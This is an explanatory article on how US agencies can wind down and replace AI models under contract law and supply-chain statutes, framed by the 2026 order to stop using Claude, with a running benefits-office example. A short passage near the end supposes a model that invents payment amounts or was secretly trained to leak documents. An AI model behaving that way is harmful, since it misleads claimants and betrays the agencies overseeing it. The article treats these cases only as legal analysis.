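# Emergency wind-down and transition rules in government AI contracts

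## Government AI contracts and the ways they end

Government agencies buy access to AI models from private companies, and occasionally an agency has to stop using one at short notice. Contract clauses, procurement regulations and a few national security statutes determine who may order the stop, what the supplier can still charge, whether it must help with the handover, and how the agency may buy something else in the meantime. Officials call the stopping "wind-down" and the move to a replacement "transition".

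The United States government needed all of these rules at once on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using the technology of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had refused to lift two limits on military use. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase Claude out, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. The Defense Secretary declared the company a risk to national security but said in the same message that it would keep serving the military for up to six months, while civilian offices with far less at stake got no transition period. This raises the general question of whether the rules favour keeping an AI system running over stopping it.

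### How a model reaches an agency

A contract binds the parties that signed it. The government's contracting officer has the authority to sign, change and end the contract, and can give binding instructions to the prime contractor, the company that signed with the government. Companies further down the chain have agreements with the prime contractor or with each other, so the contracting officer has no direct authority over them. The developer of a model can be the prime contractor or any company below it, so an agency that wants a model switched off has to work out which company it has a contract with.

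In the simplest case, the government contracts directly with the developer, so the company that takes the contracting officer's instructions also controls the model. A small team can also buy directly by putting a subscription on a government purchase card. The current rules require no written clauses for purchases that small, so the team may have only the vendor's own exit terms.

Many agencies buy instead from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Schedule sales passed $52.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to GSA, and in August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. A schedule purchase involves both GSA's contract with the vendor and an order that an individual agency places under it. When GSA took Anthropic off the schedule on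 27 February, agencies could no longer place new orders with Anthropic through it. Terminating an existing order falls to the contracting officer of the agency that placed it. GSA also runs USAi, a free platform on which agencies try out models from several companies. If an agency uses a model only there, it has no order to terminate, and GSA can remove the model without asking the agency.

When an agency buys through a reseller, the reseller holds the government contract and the developer is its supplier, so the agency can instruct only the reseller. The standard clause for commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4, partly makes up for this. If the government terminates, the contractor must stop work and "immediately cause any and all of its suppliers and subcontractors to cease work", according to the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), which reproduces the current text. The clause does not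 similarly require those suppliers to keep working while the agency looks for a replacement. The developer's licence also matters, because under FAR 12.107 the government should have only the rights that the licence specifies, and agencies are generally to accept the licence that other customers get. Whether an agency can retrieve its stored prompts after the end date, for instance, may depend on terms that the developer wrote for all its customers.

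Claude reached much of the federal government largely through Amazon Web Services, which gave Anthropic its first foothold in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). In such cases, the agency's contract is with the cloud host or a reseller, and the model is one of many services available under it. Terminating the whole contract would also cut off the databases and storage that the agency keeps there. It makes more sense to have the agency's own administrators or the host block only that model.

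An agency may also use a model through another company's product. For example, a contractor might sell it a document-analysis tool that sends requests to a language model the agency never chose and may not know about. The government can instruct the prime contractor, which then has to pass the instruction on through flow-down terms (terms that a prime contractor must impose on its subcontractors). The law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, warned contractors on Pentagon work that they might have to certify that they no longer used Claude. An agency can terminate all or part of the contract on its own authority, but to keep the tool with a different model it has to negotiate, because paragraph (d) of the standard commercial clause allows changes only by written agreement.

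An order to "agencies" also has to pass through an operating contract before it binds staff at laboratories that the government owns and outside organisations run. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. A private company operates the first and the California Institute of Technology operates the second.

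The last route is the other transaction agreement, which the Defense Department uses mostly for research and prototypes. It is not a FAR contract, so the standard termination clauses apply only if the negotiators write them in. The government can instruct whoever signed, as far as the agreement allows, but the signatory is sometimes a consortium manager and the developer only a member. In July 2025 the department made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. News reports call these awards contracts, but one would have to read the agreements to know whether FAR clauses govern how they end.

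These routes can operate at the same time within one agency. After a court paused the President's directive in March 2026, GSA (2026) listed what it was restoring, which was more than a letter to one contractor would have covered: system integrations with Anthropic products, Claude models in its internal chat tool, models in outward-facing services, and the schedule listing.

### Contract, payment, access and use

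Ending an agency's relationship with an AI supplier can mean ending the contract, the payments, the agency's access to the model, or the staff's use of it. Different people control each of these, and they can end on different dates.

A contract ends when it expires or when the contracting officer terminates it. The officer's termination powers differ in what they cost the government and what they require. The government often still owes money after a contract ends. If it terminates for convenience, meaning without fault by the contractor, the standard commercial clause gives the contractor a share of the price for the work done so far, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. An agency that has paid for a year in advance, however, can stop using the model in March and have no payment left to withhold. Under the OneGov agreement that GSA (2025) made with Anthropic, each participating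 agency got up to a year of Claude for one dollar. Cancelling that agreement saved almost no money, and an agency with work built on the service had to budget for a replacement from scratch.

Access to a model depends on accounts, keys and network connections, and the developer, a cloud host or the agency's own administrators can cut it off. Use is what people and software do with that access. It ends when managers tell staff to stop and engineers remove the model from the programs that call it.

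In the first days after the February order, agencies moved to end their use of Anthropic's products in different ways. GSA terminated the OneGov contract on the day of the order. The Department of Health and Human Services ended access by disabling its enterprise version of Claude internally. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*, which drew on the court record, reports that the State Department kept its chatbot but switched the model behind it from Claude to one of OpenAI's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that the department would end all use of Anthropic products. Such an announcement commits the department's staff, but a contracting officer still has to deal with any underlying contract.

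The President's order applied to use of the model, whereas termination clauses apply to contracts and payment. An agency could therefore comply on the first day by blocking the model and deal with the contract later. It could also terminate a contract promptly and then find the same model still in use through a cloud account or another contractor's software. This mistake is easy to make because the contracting officer's files list contracts, but not necessarily the models they include.

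### The rulebook and its rewrite

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, governs most federal purchasing. Agencies add their own supplements, such as the Defense Department's DFARS and GSA's GSAR. An executive order of April 2025 called for cutting the FAR back to provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing, and the rewrite is still under way.

Formal rulemaking is slow, so the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first posted model texts. Agencies then adopted them as class deviations, which are approved departures from the printed regulation. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* counted 24 agencies with a deviation for Part 12, which covers commercial products and services and so matters most for buying a language model. Under GSA's version, staff follow the new text instead of the codified one. The Defense Department, now also called the Department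 of War, announced its first 31 deviations in *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Phase 1 Class Deviations* (2025), effective 1 February 2026. Later batches took effect on 1 February, 17 February and 16 March, according to the Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *News* (2026). The order to drop Claude came between the last two dates, so Pentagon contracting officers had to plan an exit while they were switching to new rules.

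The permanent rules are to follow in 12 proposals, four of which the FAR Council published on 23 June 2026. These four include Part 49 on terminations, Part 6 on competition and Part 18 on emergency purchases, according to a list from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government. One change would make it easier to end contracts. Contracting officers would no longer have to coordinate with auditors on every termination settlement proposal above $2 million, and could decide based on risk instead, according to OMB (2026), the White House budget office. This does little for commercial contracts, since the current Part 12 already keeps their terminations out of Part 49.

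Four more proposals followed on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October. They cover Part 12 and Part 8, which deals with the schedules. They give no date for final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). On 22 September GSA proposed to move the ordering procedures for its schedules into the GSAR. In its overview, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expects the last four proposals before the end of 2026. That set includes Part 42, on contract administration, and Part 43, on contract modifications. An agency needs both when it winds down a supplier's contract.

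Two government contracts for the same AI model can carry different clauses. Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* warns contractors that they may hold some contracts under the original FAR, others under the deviation text and, eventually, others under the final rules. The date in a clause's title helps to tell the versions apart. The current commercial clause, for example, is marked "DEVIATION NOV 2025".

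| Subject | Current number | Number in the codified FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for commercial software | 12.107 | 12.212 |
| Schedules and other government-wide contracts come first | 12.200 | no equivalent in Part 12 |
| Instructions for terminating a commercial contract | 12.304 | 12.403 |
| Changes only by written agreement | 52.212-4(d) | 52.212-4(c) |
| Termination for convenience | 52.212-4(l) | unchanged |
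| Termination for cause | 52.212-4(m) | unchanged |
| Licence terms that would make the government indemnify the supplier | 52.212-4(s) | 52.212-4(u) |
| Security prohibitions and exclusions | 52.240-91 | several clauses, among them 52.204-23, 52.204-25, 52.204-27 and 52.204-30 |

The two termination paragraphs kept the same letters in the FAR rewrite, so the government's basic power to end a contract looks much the same as before. The security exclusions moved furthest, because the FAR Council gathered them into Part 40. The June 2026 proposal keeps them there, as Wiley reports in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026).

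### A benefits office with 200 days to fill

Suppose caseworkers at a federal benefits office use a language model to summarise claim files and draft letters to claimants. The office buys the model through a reseller for $12 million a year, billed at a fixed $1 million a month. The contract is for a commercial service and includes the current version of 52.212-4. The office's only agreement with the developer is the licence attached to the contract. Before another model can handle claimants' records, the office's security staff have to authorise it and its caseworkers have to test it, which takes 200 days in total.

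If this office had received the February order to stop at once, its replacement would not have been ready until 15 September 2026. Even the Pentagon's six months would have run out 19 days too early, on 27 August. Keeping the old model for those 200 days would cost about $6.6 million at the contract price. The contracting officer could terminate the contract with a single notice to the reseller, which would then have to tell the developer to stop. The standard terms would not require either company to help the office until the replacement was ready. The office could instead leave the contract in place and tell its caseworkers to stop using the model, but it would still owe $1 million a month.

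## Choosing the legal means to stop

An agency that has decided to stop using an AI model can turn it off, or it can use a legal power to end the contract or exclude the supplier. The table lists these options from mildest to most drastic. Apart from the row on stop-work orders, the contract rows assume a commercial service, such as a subscription to a language model.

| Means | Who decides | Notice and proof | How fast | What the government owes | How the supplier can challenge it |
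|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasing use | Agency managers | None | Same day | The full price, if fixed | Nothing to challenge while the agency pays |
| Declining an option year | Contracting officer | None | End of the current period | The price up to that date | Must usually prove bad faith |
| Stop-work order (non-commercial contracts) | Contracting officer | Written order, no proof of fault | On delivery, for up to 90 days | Extra costs of the delay, if work resumes | Claim for more money |
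| Termination for convenience, partial or full | Contracting officer | Notice, no proof of fault | Immediately | A share of the price for work done, plus reasonable closing charges | Claim for more money, or proof of bad faith |
| Termination for cause | Contracting officer | Proof of default, and a chance to fix it unless delivery was late | After that chance has passed | The price of accepted work only | Appeal, which can turn it into a termination for convenience |
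| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Written findings and notice to Congress | Once both are complete | Whatever the contract provides | Lawsuit, with limits if the Secretary withholds the reasons |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of the agency | Officials' recommendation, 30 days for a reply, written findings | After the reply, or at once if urgent | Whatever the contract provides | Petition to a federal appeals court |
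| Order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, Secretary of Defense or Director of National Intelligence | Council's recommendation and 30 days for a reply | On the date in the order | Whatever the contract provides | Petition to a federal appeals court |

A contracting officer can use the government's powers over the contract without a decision from the agency head. Exclusion requires a decision by an official at or near the top of a department, and Congress designed it with sabotage and spying in mind.

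### Ceasing use and declining an option

An agency needs no legal power to stop using a model. It bought access but did not promise to use it, so the supplier has no grounds for complaint as long as the agency keeps paying. A fixed fee like the benefits office's stays due, but an agency that pays per query would see its bill fall immediately, down to any minimum it had agreed to. The contract stays in force, so staff can go back to the model if the worry proves unfounded.

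Many service contracts run for a base year followed by option years, and the government alone decides whether to take up each option. If the contracting officer does nothing, the contract ends when the current year does, and the agency owes no closing costs. The drawback is that the agency has to wait until then. If the benefits office wanted to stop after month five and relied on declining its next option, it would pay for another seven months, or $7 million.

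### Pausing the work

Under the standard stop-work clause, FAR 52.242-15, the contracting officer can order a contractor in writing to stop all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the contractor agrees. Within that period, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If the work resumes, the contractor can claim more money and a later deadline to make up for the delay.

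A stop-work order would suit an AI system under suspicion, but the clause that allows one belongs to non-commercial contracts. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) lists the clauses that officers may put in a commercial contract but does not include a stop-work clause. Officers need an approved deviation to add one, unless their agency's own supplement calls for it (GSA has drafted an AI clause with suspension rights). If the signed contract has no such clause, the supplier has to agree to any pause.

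Suppose the caseworkers notice wrong payment amounts in some draft letters, and the benefits office wants two weeks to investigate. The office can turn the model off, but it will still pay about $460,000 for those two weeks.

### Termination for convenience

Paragraph (l) of the standard commercial clause, FAR 52.212-4, lets the contracting officer terminate all or part of a contract for convenience without warning. Acceptable reasons include restructuring an agency's contracts and bringing the work in-house, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

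Under the codified rule, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination*, officers are to use the termination power only in the government's best interests. The current text at 12.304 omits that sentence. The omission probably matters little in court, because a contractor who contests the termination decision itself generally has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

The government pays the supplier a percentage of the price equal to the percentage of the work performed before the notice. The supplier can prove the charges resulting from the termination with its ordinary business records, and paragraph (l) gives the government no right to audit those records. The supplier gets nothing for work or costs it could reasonably have avoided, and the formula includes no profit on the months it will not deliver.

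Say the benefits office terminates at the end of month five. The reseller has done $5 million of work on the $12 million contract and can prove $400,000 of closing costs. The settlement is:

(5/12 × $12 million) + $400,000 = $5.4 million

The office has already paid five monthly invoices, so it has only the $400,000 left to pay. It saves $6.6 million over the rest of the year and can put that money towards a replacement if its budget rules allow.

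That saving partly depends on the reseller's own deal with the developer. Suppose the reseller had promised the developer $750,000 a month for the full year, with no right to end the deal early. It would owe another $5.25 million for the remaining seven months and would probably try to claim that as a charge resulting from the termination. The government could answer that the reseller should have negotiated a matching right to end its deal with the developer. If the reseller won, the office's saving would shrink to $1.35 million.

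#### If the office had prepaid for the year

Suppose the office had paid the whole $12 million for an annual licence on the first day. How much it recovers depends on how the contract describes what the supplier sold. If the contract describes a service delivered month by month, the supplier has still performed only five-twelfths of the work. It keeps $5.4 million, including closing costs, and returns $6.6 million. If the contract describes a licence delivered in full on the first day, the supplier can argue that it has performed all of the work and may keep the $12 million, in which case termination would save nothing.

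The contract's order of precedence may help the supplier. Under paragraph (r) of the standard clause, if parts of the contract conflict, the schedule of supplies and services comes first, addenda come fourth, and the termination paragraph comes sixth, as part of a residual group. The developer's licence normally enters the contract as an addendum, so a supplier could argue that a licence term making the annual fee non-refundable outranks the settlement formula, unless federal law overrides that term.

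Even if the office has the better argument, it still has to collect the money. The contractor must return any overpayment it becomes aware of. The contracting officer can also demand repayment, issue a final decision if the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, and charge interest. The contractor can appeal, and may keep the money in the meantime unless the government can deduct it from other payments.

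#### Partial terminations, non-commercial contracts and second thoughts

Partial termination suits a model that an agency buys as one of many cloud services, if the contract prices the model separately. It also allows an exit in stages. The benefits office could end letter drafting in one month and file summaries three months later, if it had bought them as separate items. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes termination from removing work under a Changes clause. In non-commercial contracts, that clause usually lets the officer order changes without the supplier's agreement. An officer who wants to cut work from a commercial contract against the supplier's wishes has to terminate that part.

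A non-commercial contract, such as one to build a model for a particular weapon system, follows Part 49. The current text, in *FAR Overhaul*, requires a written notice that states the ground for the termination, its effective date and its extent. The contractor must promptly report any special circumstances that prevent it from stopping. Its settlement starts from costs rather than a percentage of the price. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation clause, the settlement is the sum of the price of completed work that the government accepted, the costs incurred on the rest of the work, and the cost of settling with subcontractors.

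The current texts conflict on whether officers can use Part 49 when terminating a commercial contract. Section 12.304 bars them from using its procedures, while section 49.002 still allows them to use it as guidance where it does not conflict with Part 12. Part 12 prevails when the two are inconsistent, so the stricter rule should apply. The difference matters if an agency terminates a contract and then changes its mind. Under Part 49, the contracting office can reinstate terminated work if the government still needs the work, reinstatement benefits the government, and the contractor consents in writing. Part 12 has no such procedure, so the parties would need a new agreement. In both cases the supplier can refuse, so an agency that terminates too quickly may be unable to get the model back.

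A supplier that disputes the settlement can bring a claim to the contracting officer under the Contract Disputes Act, then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. It can win money there, but neither will normally make the agency resume using the service. A developer that sold through a reseller usually has no contract claim against the government and has to seek payment from the reseller.

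### Termination for cause

The government can terminate for cause if the supplier defaults, breaks any term of the contract, or fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when asked. Unless the problem is late delivery, the contracting officer must first send a cure notice, which gives the supplier time to fix the problem. The commercial clause sets no length for this period, but the standard default clause for non-commercial fixed-price contracts requires at least ten days.

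If the supplier does not fix the problem, the officer sends a second letter that states the reasons for termination, the remedies the government wants (or a date by which it will name them) and the supplier's right to appeal. The officer must also report the termination to a federal database of contractors' records, which other agencies consult before making awards. A supplier therefore has reason to contest a termination even when little money is at stake.

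If the benefits office validly terminated for cause after month five, it would pay for the five months it had accepted but not the $400,000 of closing costs. If a replacement for the other seven months cost $8 million instead of $7 million, the office could try to recover the extra $1 million from the reseller. Under the codified rule, this was the government's preferred remedy. The current text drops that guidance, but the clause still preserves every remedy the law provides.

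If a board or court later finds the termination improper, the clause converts it to a termination for convenience. The office would then owe the $400,000 and could not charge the reseller for the replacement, but it would not owe the reseller's profit on the seven lost months. A contracting officer who wrongly alleges cause therefore takes a fairly small financial risk, although the litigation may last for years.

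Proving the default is harder. Paragraph (f) excuses failures beyond the supplier's control and lists acts of the government as an example. A reseller that cannot deliver Claude because another part of the government has banned it would have a strong defence. A developer does not default merely by refusing to drop usage limits already in its contract, because both sides must agree to changes. During any such dispute, the supplier must keep performing until the officer terminates the contract.

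### Supply-chain exclusion

The three exclusion statutes let officials keep a supplier out of government purchasing because of a national security risk, but they do not replace the termination clauses. Two of them, sections 3252 and 4713, cover actions such as rejecting a bidder, refusing an order or barring a subcontractor, but do not list terminating an existing contract. An agency that excludes a current supplier will usually also have to terminate the contract for convenience and pay the settlement.

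#### 10 U.S.C. 3252, for defense systems

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, lets the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force exclude a supplier. The Secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Before acting, the Secretary must also send congressional committees a summary of the risk assessment and of the less intrusive measures considered. The section does not require the Secretary to warn the supplier or hear its side.

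Congress loosened the procedure in December 2024. Until then, the Secretary needed a joint recommendation from the department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on an intelligence assessment that the risk was significant. The acquisition chief also had to agree with the finding. Consultation has replaced both the recommendation and the agreement. Congress also removed a limit on how far down the department the Secretary could delegate the decision.

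The power covers only national security systems and information technology bought for them. DFARS also requires the solicitation, order or contract to include a requirement or evaluation factor on supply-chain risk. A benefits office could not use the power, nor could the Defense Department use it for an office chatbot unconnected to national security systems.

If the Secretary finds that disclosing the reasons for an exclusion would endanger national security, the supplier cannot have the exclusion reviewed in a bid protest at the Government Accountability Office or in federal court. Anthropic's litigation has raised the question of whether other kinds of lawsuit can succeed.

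#### 41 U.S.C. 4713, for any agency

The head of any executive agency, including the Defense Department and NASA, may use Section 4713. It covers all information technology, including cloud services, so it would apply to the benefits office's model if the purchase or contract dealt with supply-chain risk in one of the ways the section describes.

The normal procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, has four steps:

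1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because of a significant supply-chain risk.
2. The agency notifies the supplier, explains as much of the basis as security allows, and gives it 30 days to respond.
3. The agency head considers the response, consults the chief information security officer, and makes written findings on necessity and on less intrusive measures. The findings also have to state which purchase or class of purchases the exclusion covers.
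4. The agency head notifies Congress.

In an urgent case, the agency head can delay the notices to the supplier and Congress and decide without hearing from the supplier. They must then use the power within 60 days of the decision, notify Congress within seven days of the purchasing actions taken, and complete the skipped steps as soon as practicable. If the supplier's late response is persuasive, the agency head must modify the decision.

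An agency head can delegate the power no lower than one level below the deputy secretary. The agency head must also review every exclusion each year. The power expires at the end of 2033. Under 41 U.S.C. 1327, a supplier can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of notice.

#### Government-wide exclusion and removal orders

The U.S. Congress created section 4713 in a 2018 Act that also set up a system for orders that can bind many agencies at once. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, can recommend that agencies stop buying a product or remove it from their systems. The supplier gets 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for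 the intelligence agencies. The supplier can petition the same appeals court within 60 days.

Of the exclusion measures, only a removal order is aimed directly at software an agency already runs. An agency can ask the official who issued the order for an exemption, which may cover a particular system or last for a limited time. The agency must explain how compliance would harm its mission and how the agency would reduce the risk in the meantime. Sections 3252 and 4713 contain no exemption procedure, but an agency head acting under section 4713 can spare an essential system by leaving it out of the written decision's scope.

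#### How far exclusion reaches down the supply chain

Sections 3252 and 4713 both allow an agency to refuse to let a prime contractor use a particular subcontractor, or to direct the prime contractor to exclude that company from work under the contract. For government-wide orders, the codified clause, FAR 52.204-30, requires contractors to check a federal website for new orders at least every three months, report any banned product they find in their contract work, and pass these duties on to subcontractors. Contractors can also ask for an exemption. The bans apply even to a team that bought a subscription with a purchase card.

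The statutes tie these subcontracting powers to government contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement on Anthropic went further, barring military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Taft reported. The company argued that a designation could affect only the use of Claude in defense contracts. Anthropic has the better case on the wording of section 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a source from subcontracts for covered systems and does not mention a contractor's private business.

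### What the June 2026 proposal would change

The proposed rule on terminations would leave the government's basic rights to terminate for convenience and default as they are, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It mainly gives contractors less time to claim their money:

| Step after a termination for convenience | Current deadline | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's settlement proposal | 1 year | 90 days |
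| Request for more time to submit it | 1 year | 60 days |
| List of leftover inventory | 120 days | 60 days |
| Request for more time to submit the list | 120 days | 30 days |
| Subcontractor's settlement proposal (recommended) | 6 months | 30 days |

If these deadlines had applied to a non-commercial contract that ended on 27 February 2026, the contractor would have had to submit its proposal by 28 May and know by 28 April whether it needed longer. If a contractor misses the deadline without an extension, the contracting officer can set the amount alone and the contractor loses the right to appeal it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026).

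The FAR Council expects its proposed 90-day deadline to speed up settlements. Lawyers for contractors doubt it, because a proposal would still need the same information, including resolved claims from every subcontractor. *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) predicts that some contractors will submit estimates or inflated sums to protect themselves, and that officers will have to process repeated extension requests. That seems likely for large programmes with several layers of subcontractors. A company that sold only model access has little inventory to list and should find 90 days manageable.

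For a commercial contract like the benefits office's, Part 12 sets no deadline for a settlement proposal. Inside Government Contracts notes that contractors have usually followed the one-year limit in Part 49, but that contracting officers may now start asking for proposals within 90 days. The office and its reseller would do best to agree on a deadline when the termination notice goes out. Clause numbers may also change, since the FAR Council is considering moving every clause to a new subpart with numbers that begin with 52.4, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

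### Whether an unsafe system triggers any of these powers

An agency can cease use, decline an option or terminate for convenience without finding that an AI system is unsafe. It could do so because the model costs too much, for example. A safety finding does not expand the officer's authority or reduce what the government owes. In the running example, the reseller would get its $400,000 even if the office had terminated because the model was inventing payment amounts.

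To avoid paying that, the office would have to show cause by connecting the danger to a term of the contract. It could rely on paragraph (o), the supplier's warranty that the service is fit for the purpose the contract describes. Invented amounts probably breach that warranty if the contract describes drafting accurate letters to claimants, but the office has a much weaker case if it describes only access to a general-purpose model. Paragraph (b) also lets the government demand that the supplier redo defective work, or reduce the price if that fails. These remedies take time, and under paragraph (p) the supplier is generally not liable for the wider consequences of defects in work the government has accepted. An office that thinks its model is harming claimants should turn it off before trying to show cause.

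Supply-chain exclusion is an even worse fit. Section 3252 defines the risk as an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system, but does not define "adversary". Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", which could include the developer's own staff. A model that someone secretly trained to leak documents would fall within both definitions if that person counted as an adversary. But a model that leaks documents because its training went wrong would probably fall within neither, however dangerous, because nobody sabotaged or manipulated it.

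An official could reply that any developer able to change its model remotely is a person who may manipulate it. That argument is about who controls the model, so it would also apply to a model that had passed every safety test.

Most of these powers are also optional. The U.S. Code provides for agencies to comply with exclusion and removal orders, but no provision described here requires a contracting officer or agency head to act on evidence that a model is unsafe. Any duty to switch the model off must come from the contract or from separate rules on how agencies use AI.

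## Deciding which work must continue

Before an agency switches off an AI model, it needs to know which of its duties would fail without the model. Federal continuity rules, designed mainly for disasters and attacks, provide a method for finding out. A White House budget office memorandum on AI also sometimes requires an agency to stop using a system even if nobody has ordered the supplier's removal.

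### Essential functions and how long they can wait

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the continuity directives for the executive branch. Under the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on essential functions, each agency lists the main things the law requires it to do and identifies those it cannot put off, even in an emergency. It gives each of these a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption the agency can accept before its mission suffers too badly. Work that can wait until the emergency is over is nonessential.

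An agency must be able to resume all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan, then keep them going for at least 30 days or until normal operations return. Some functions must continue without interruption because they support national duties such as defending the country.

The agency next identifies the staff, systems, data and sites that each function needs. A purchased AI model would normally count as a system, and its supplier as an external dependency (a partner outside the agency's authority). The agency has to record what the supplier provides and how long the agency could manage without it. It must also tell the supplier that an essential function depends on its product. An agency that buys through a reseller could complete these steps with the reseller and still overlook the model's developer.

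FEMA suggests scoring each threat with a simple formula:

Risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example rates the sudden loss of its AI supplier, on scales of one to five, as 3 for likelihood, 4 for vulnerability and 5 for impact, because claims would wait longer than the office can tolerate. Multiplied together, these ratings give a score of 60 out of 125. If caseworkers had practised working without the model, vulnerability might fall to 2 and impact to 4, for a score of 24. Staying on good terms with the supplier would reduce only the likelihood. The scores are rough, but they give the office a reason to prepare for losing the model.

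FEMA's list of responses to risk also includes "avoidance", which means stopping the process that causes the risk. An agency can therefore treat a dangerous model as the threat and turn it off.

The 30-day minimum is too short for an AI removal. It makes sense for a flooded building, which staff can often return to within weeks. An agency that permanently loses a supplier has to keep operating until a replacement is ready, which takes 200 days for the benefits office.

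### Which continuity rules are in force

FEMA's 2024 directives, which replaced two from 2017, are based on a presidential directive called *National Continuity Policy*. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a new memorandum with the same title. Two months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a review of all national continuity policies, including that memorandum, by September 2025. The order described the government's many lists of "functions" as overlapping and too broad, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

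The review was also supposed to implement a national strategy due in June 2025, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out a year late.

The order asked for recommendations but did not cancel any directive. The review may have since changed the 2024 requirements, so an agency should check with FEMA before relying on the 12-hour and 30-day figures. The categories may get new names, but agencies will still need to identify work that cannot be delayed.

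FEMA's directives also apply to the Defense Department, which has its own continuity policy, DoD Directive 3020.26 (2018). That policy requires the department's components to continue their mission-essential functions under all circumstances.

### Protecting a function or a product

Continuity rules protect work, and in principle an agency can use any tool that does it. Deciding emergency benefit claims could be an essential function, while running Claude would only be one way to carry it out. For example, one of FEMA's essential functions is to lead and coordinate recovery after a disaster, and the description of that function doesn't mention a specific product.

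A product can gain protection because it supports an essential function. FEMA tells agencies to list the mission-critical systems behind their essential functions as "high value assets" and to set aside resources to protect them. Once a model is listed, officials may defend it without asking whether staff could manage without it. An agency can make this less likely by defining each function by its result, such as "decide emergency claims within five days".

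Contingency plans for computer systems are closer to protecting the product. Under *SP 800-34* (2010), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to writing them, a plan mostly describes how to restore a system after a failure. That is little use if the agency may no longer run the system. The guide allows manual work as a substitute, but typically only for short disruptions.

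Agencies choose their security controls from another NIST publication, *SP 800-53*. Its contingency controls require agencies to identify their essential functions, plan to maintain them when a system fails, and test the plan. For the most sensitive systems, agencies also need backup telecommunications from a separate provider. It makes sense to apply the same principle to AI, because a second model from the same developer doesn't help if the government bans that developer. A memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 also requires national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards, with some exceptions allowed, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026).

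### What could stand in for a language model

The closest substitute is a second model from another company, like the OpenAI model that the State Department used for its chatbot. Switching is quick only if the agency has already authorised and tested the second model, and the benefits office has done neither. The second model may also respond differently to the same instructions. For example, a prompt that made the first model flag a missing payslip might lead the second to guess the claimant's income. If the agency buys both models through one reseller, a dispute with that reseller could cut off both.

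An older tool, such as letter templates or a keyword search, is cheaper to keep and more predictable. It fails if the agency has let the licence lapse or if the templates still contain last year's payment rates. If a few staff used the old tool every week, they would notice such problems early.

Staff can also do the work by hand, if there are enough of them and they still know how. An agency may have left posts unfilled because the model made everyone faster. Caseworkers who joined after the agency adopted the model may have checked hundreds of summaries without having to find the relevant medical report in a 300-page file.

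Agencies do not always check whether they could cope with fewer people. The Government Accountability Office found that FEMA cut staff without considering the effects on future disaster response and had no strategic workforce plan (reported in Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). Those cuts were not about AI, but an agency in the same position would not know whether it had enough people to take over a model's work.

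The simplest way to test a fallback is to turn the model off for a day and count how much work gets done. FEMA's companion *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), on managing continuity programmes, already requires agencies to test and exercise their plans. It also directs them to set up procedures for emergency purchases and, where applicable, to write continuity requirements into contracts for at least 30 days. A one-day test would show whether the fallback works at all, but to learn whether it can last for months, the agency also has to work out how fast a backlog would grow.

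### Essential services in defense contracts

A Department of Defense contract can require the supplier to keep essential work going under DFARS 252.237-7023, *Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010). The clause covers services whose interruption could seriously impair defense systems or operations. The responsible commander, or a civilian equivalent, decides which services qualify, and the contract lists them. They usually make up only part of the contract.

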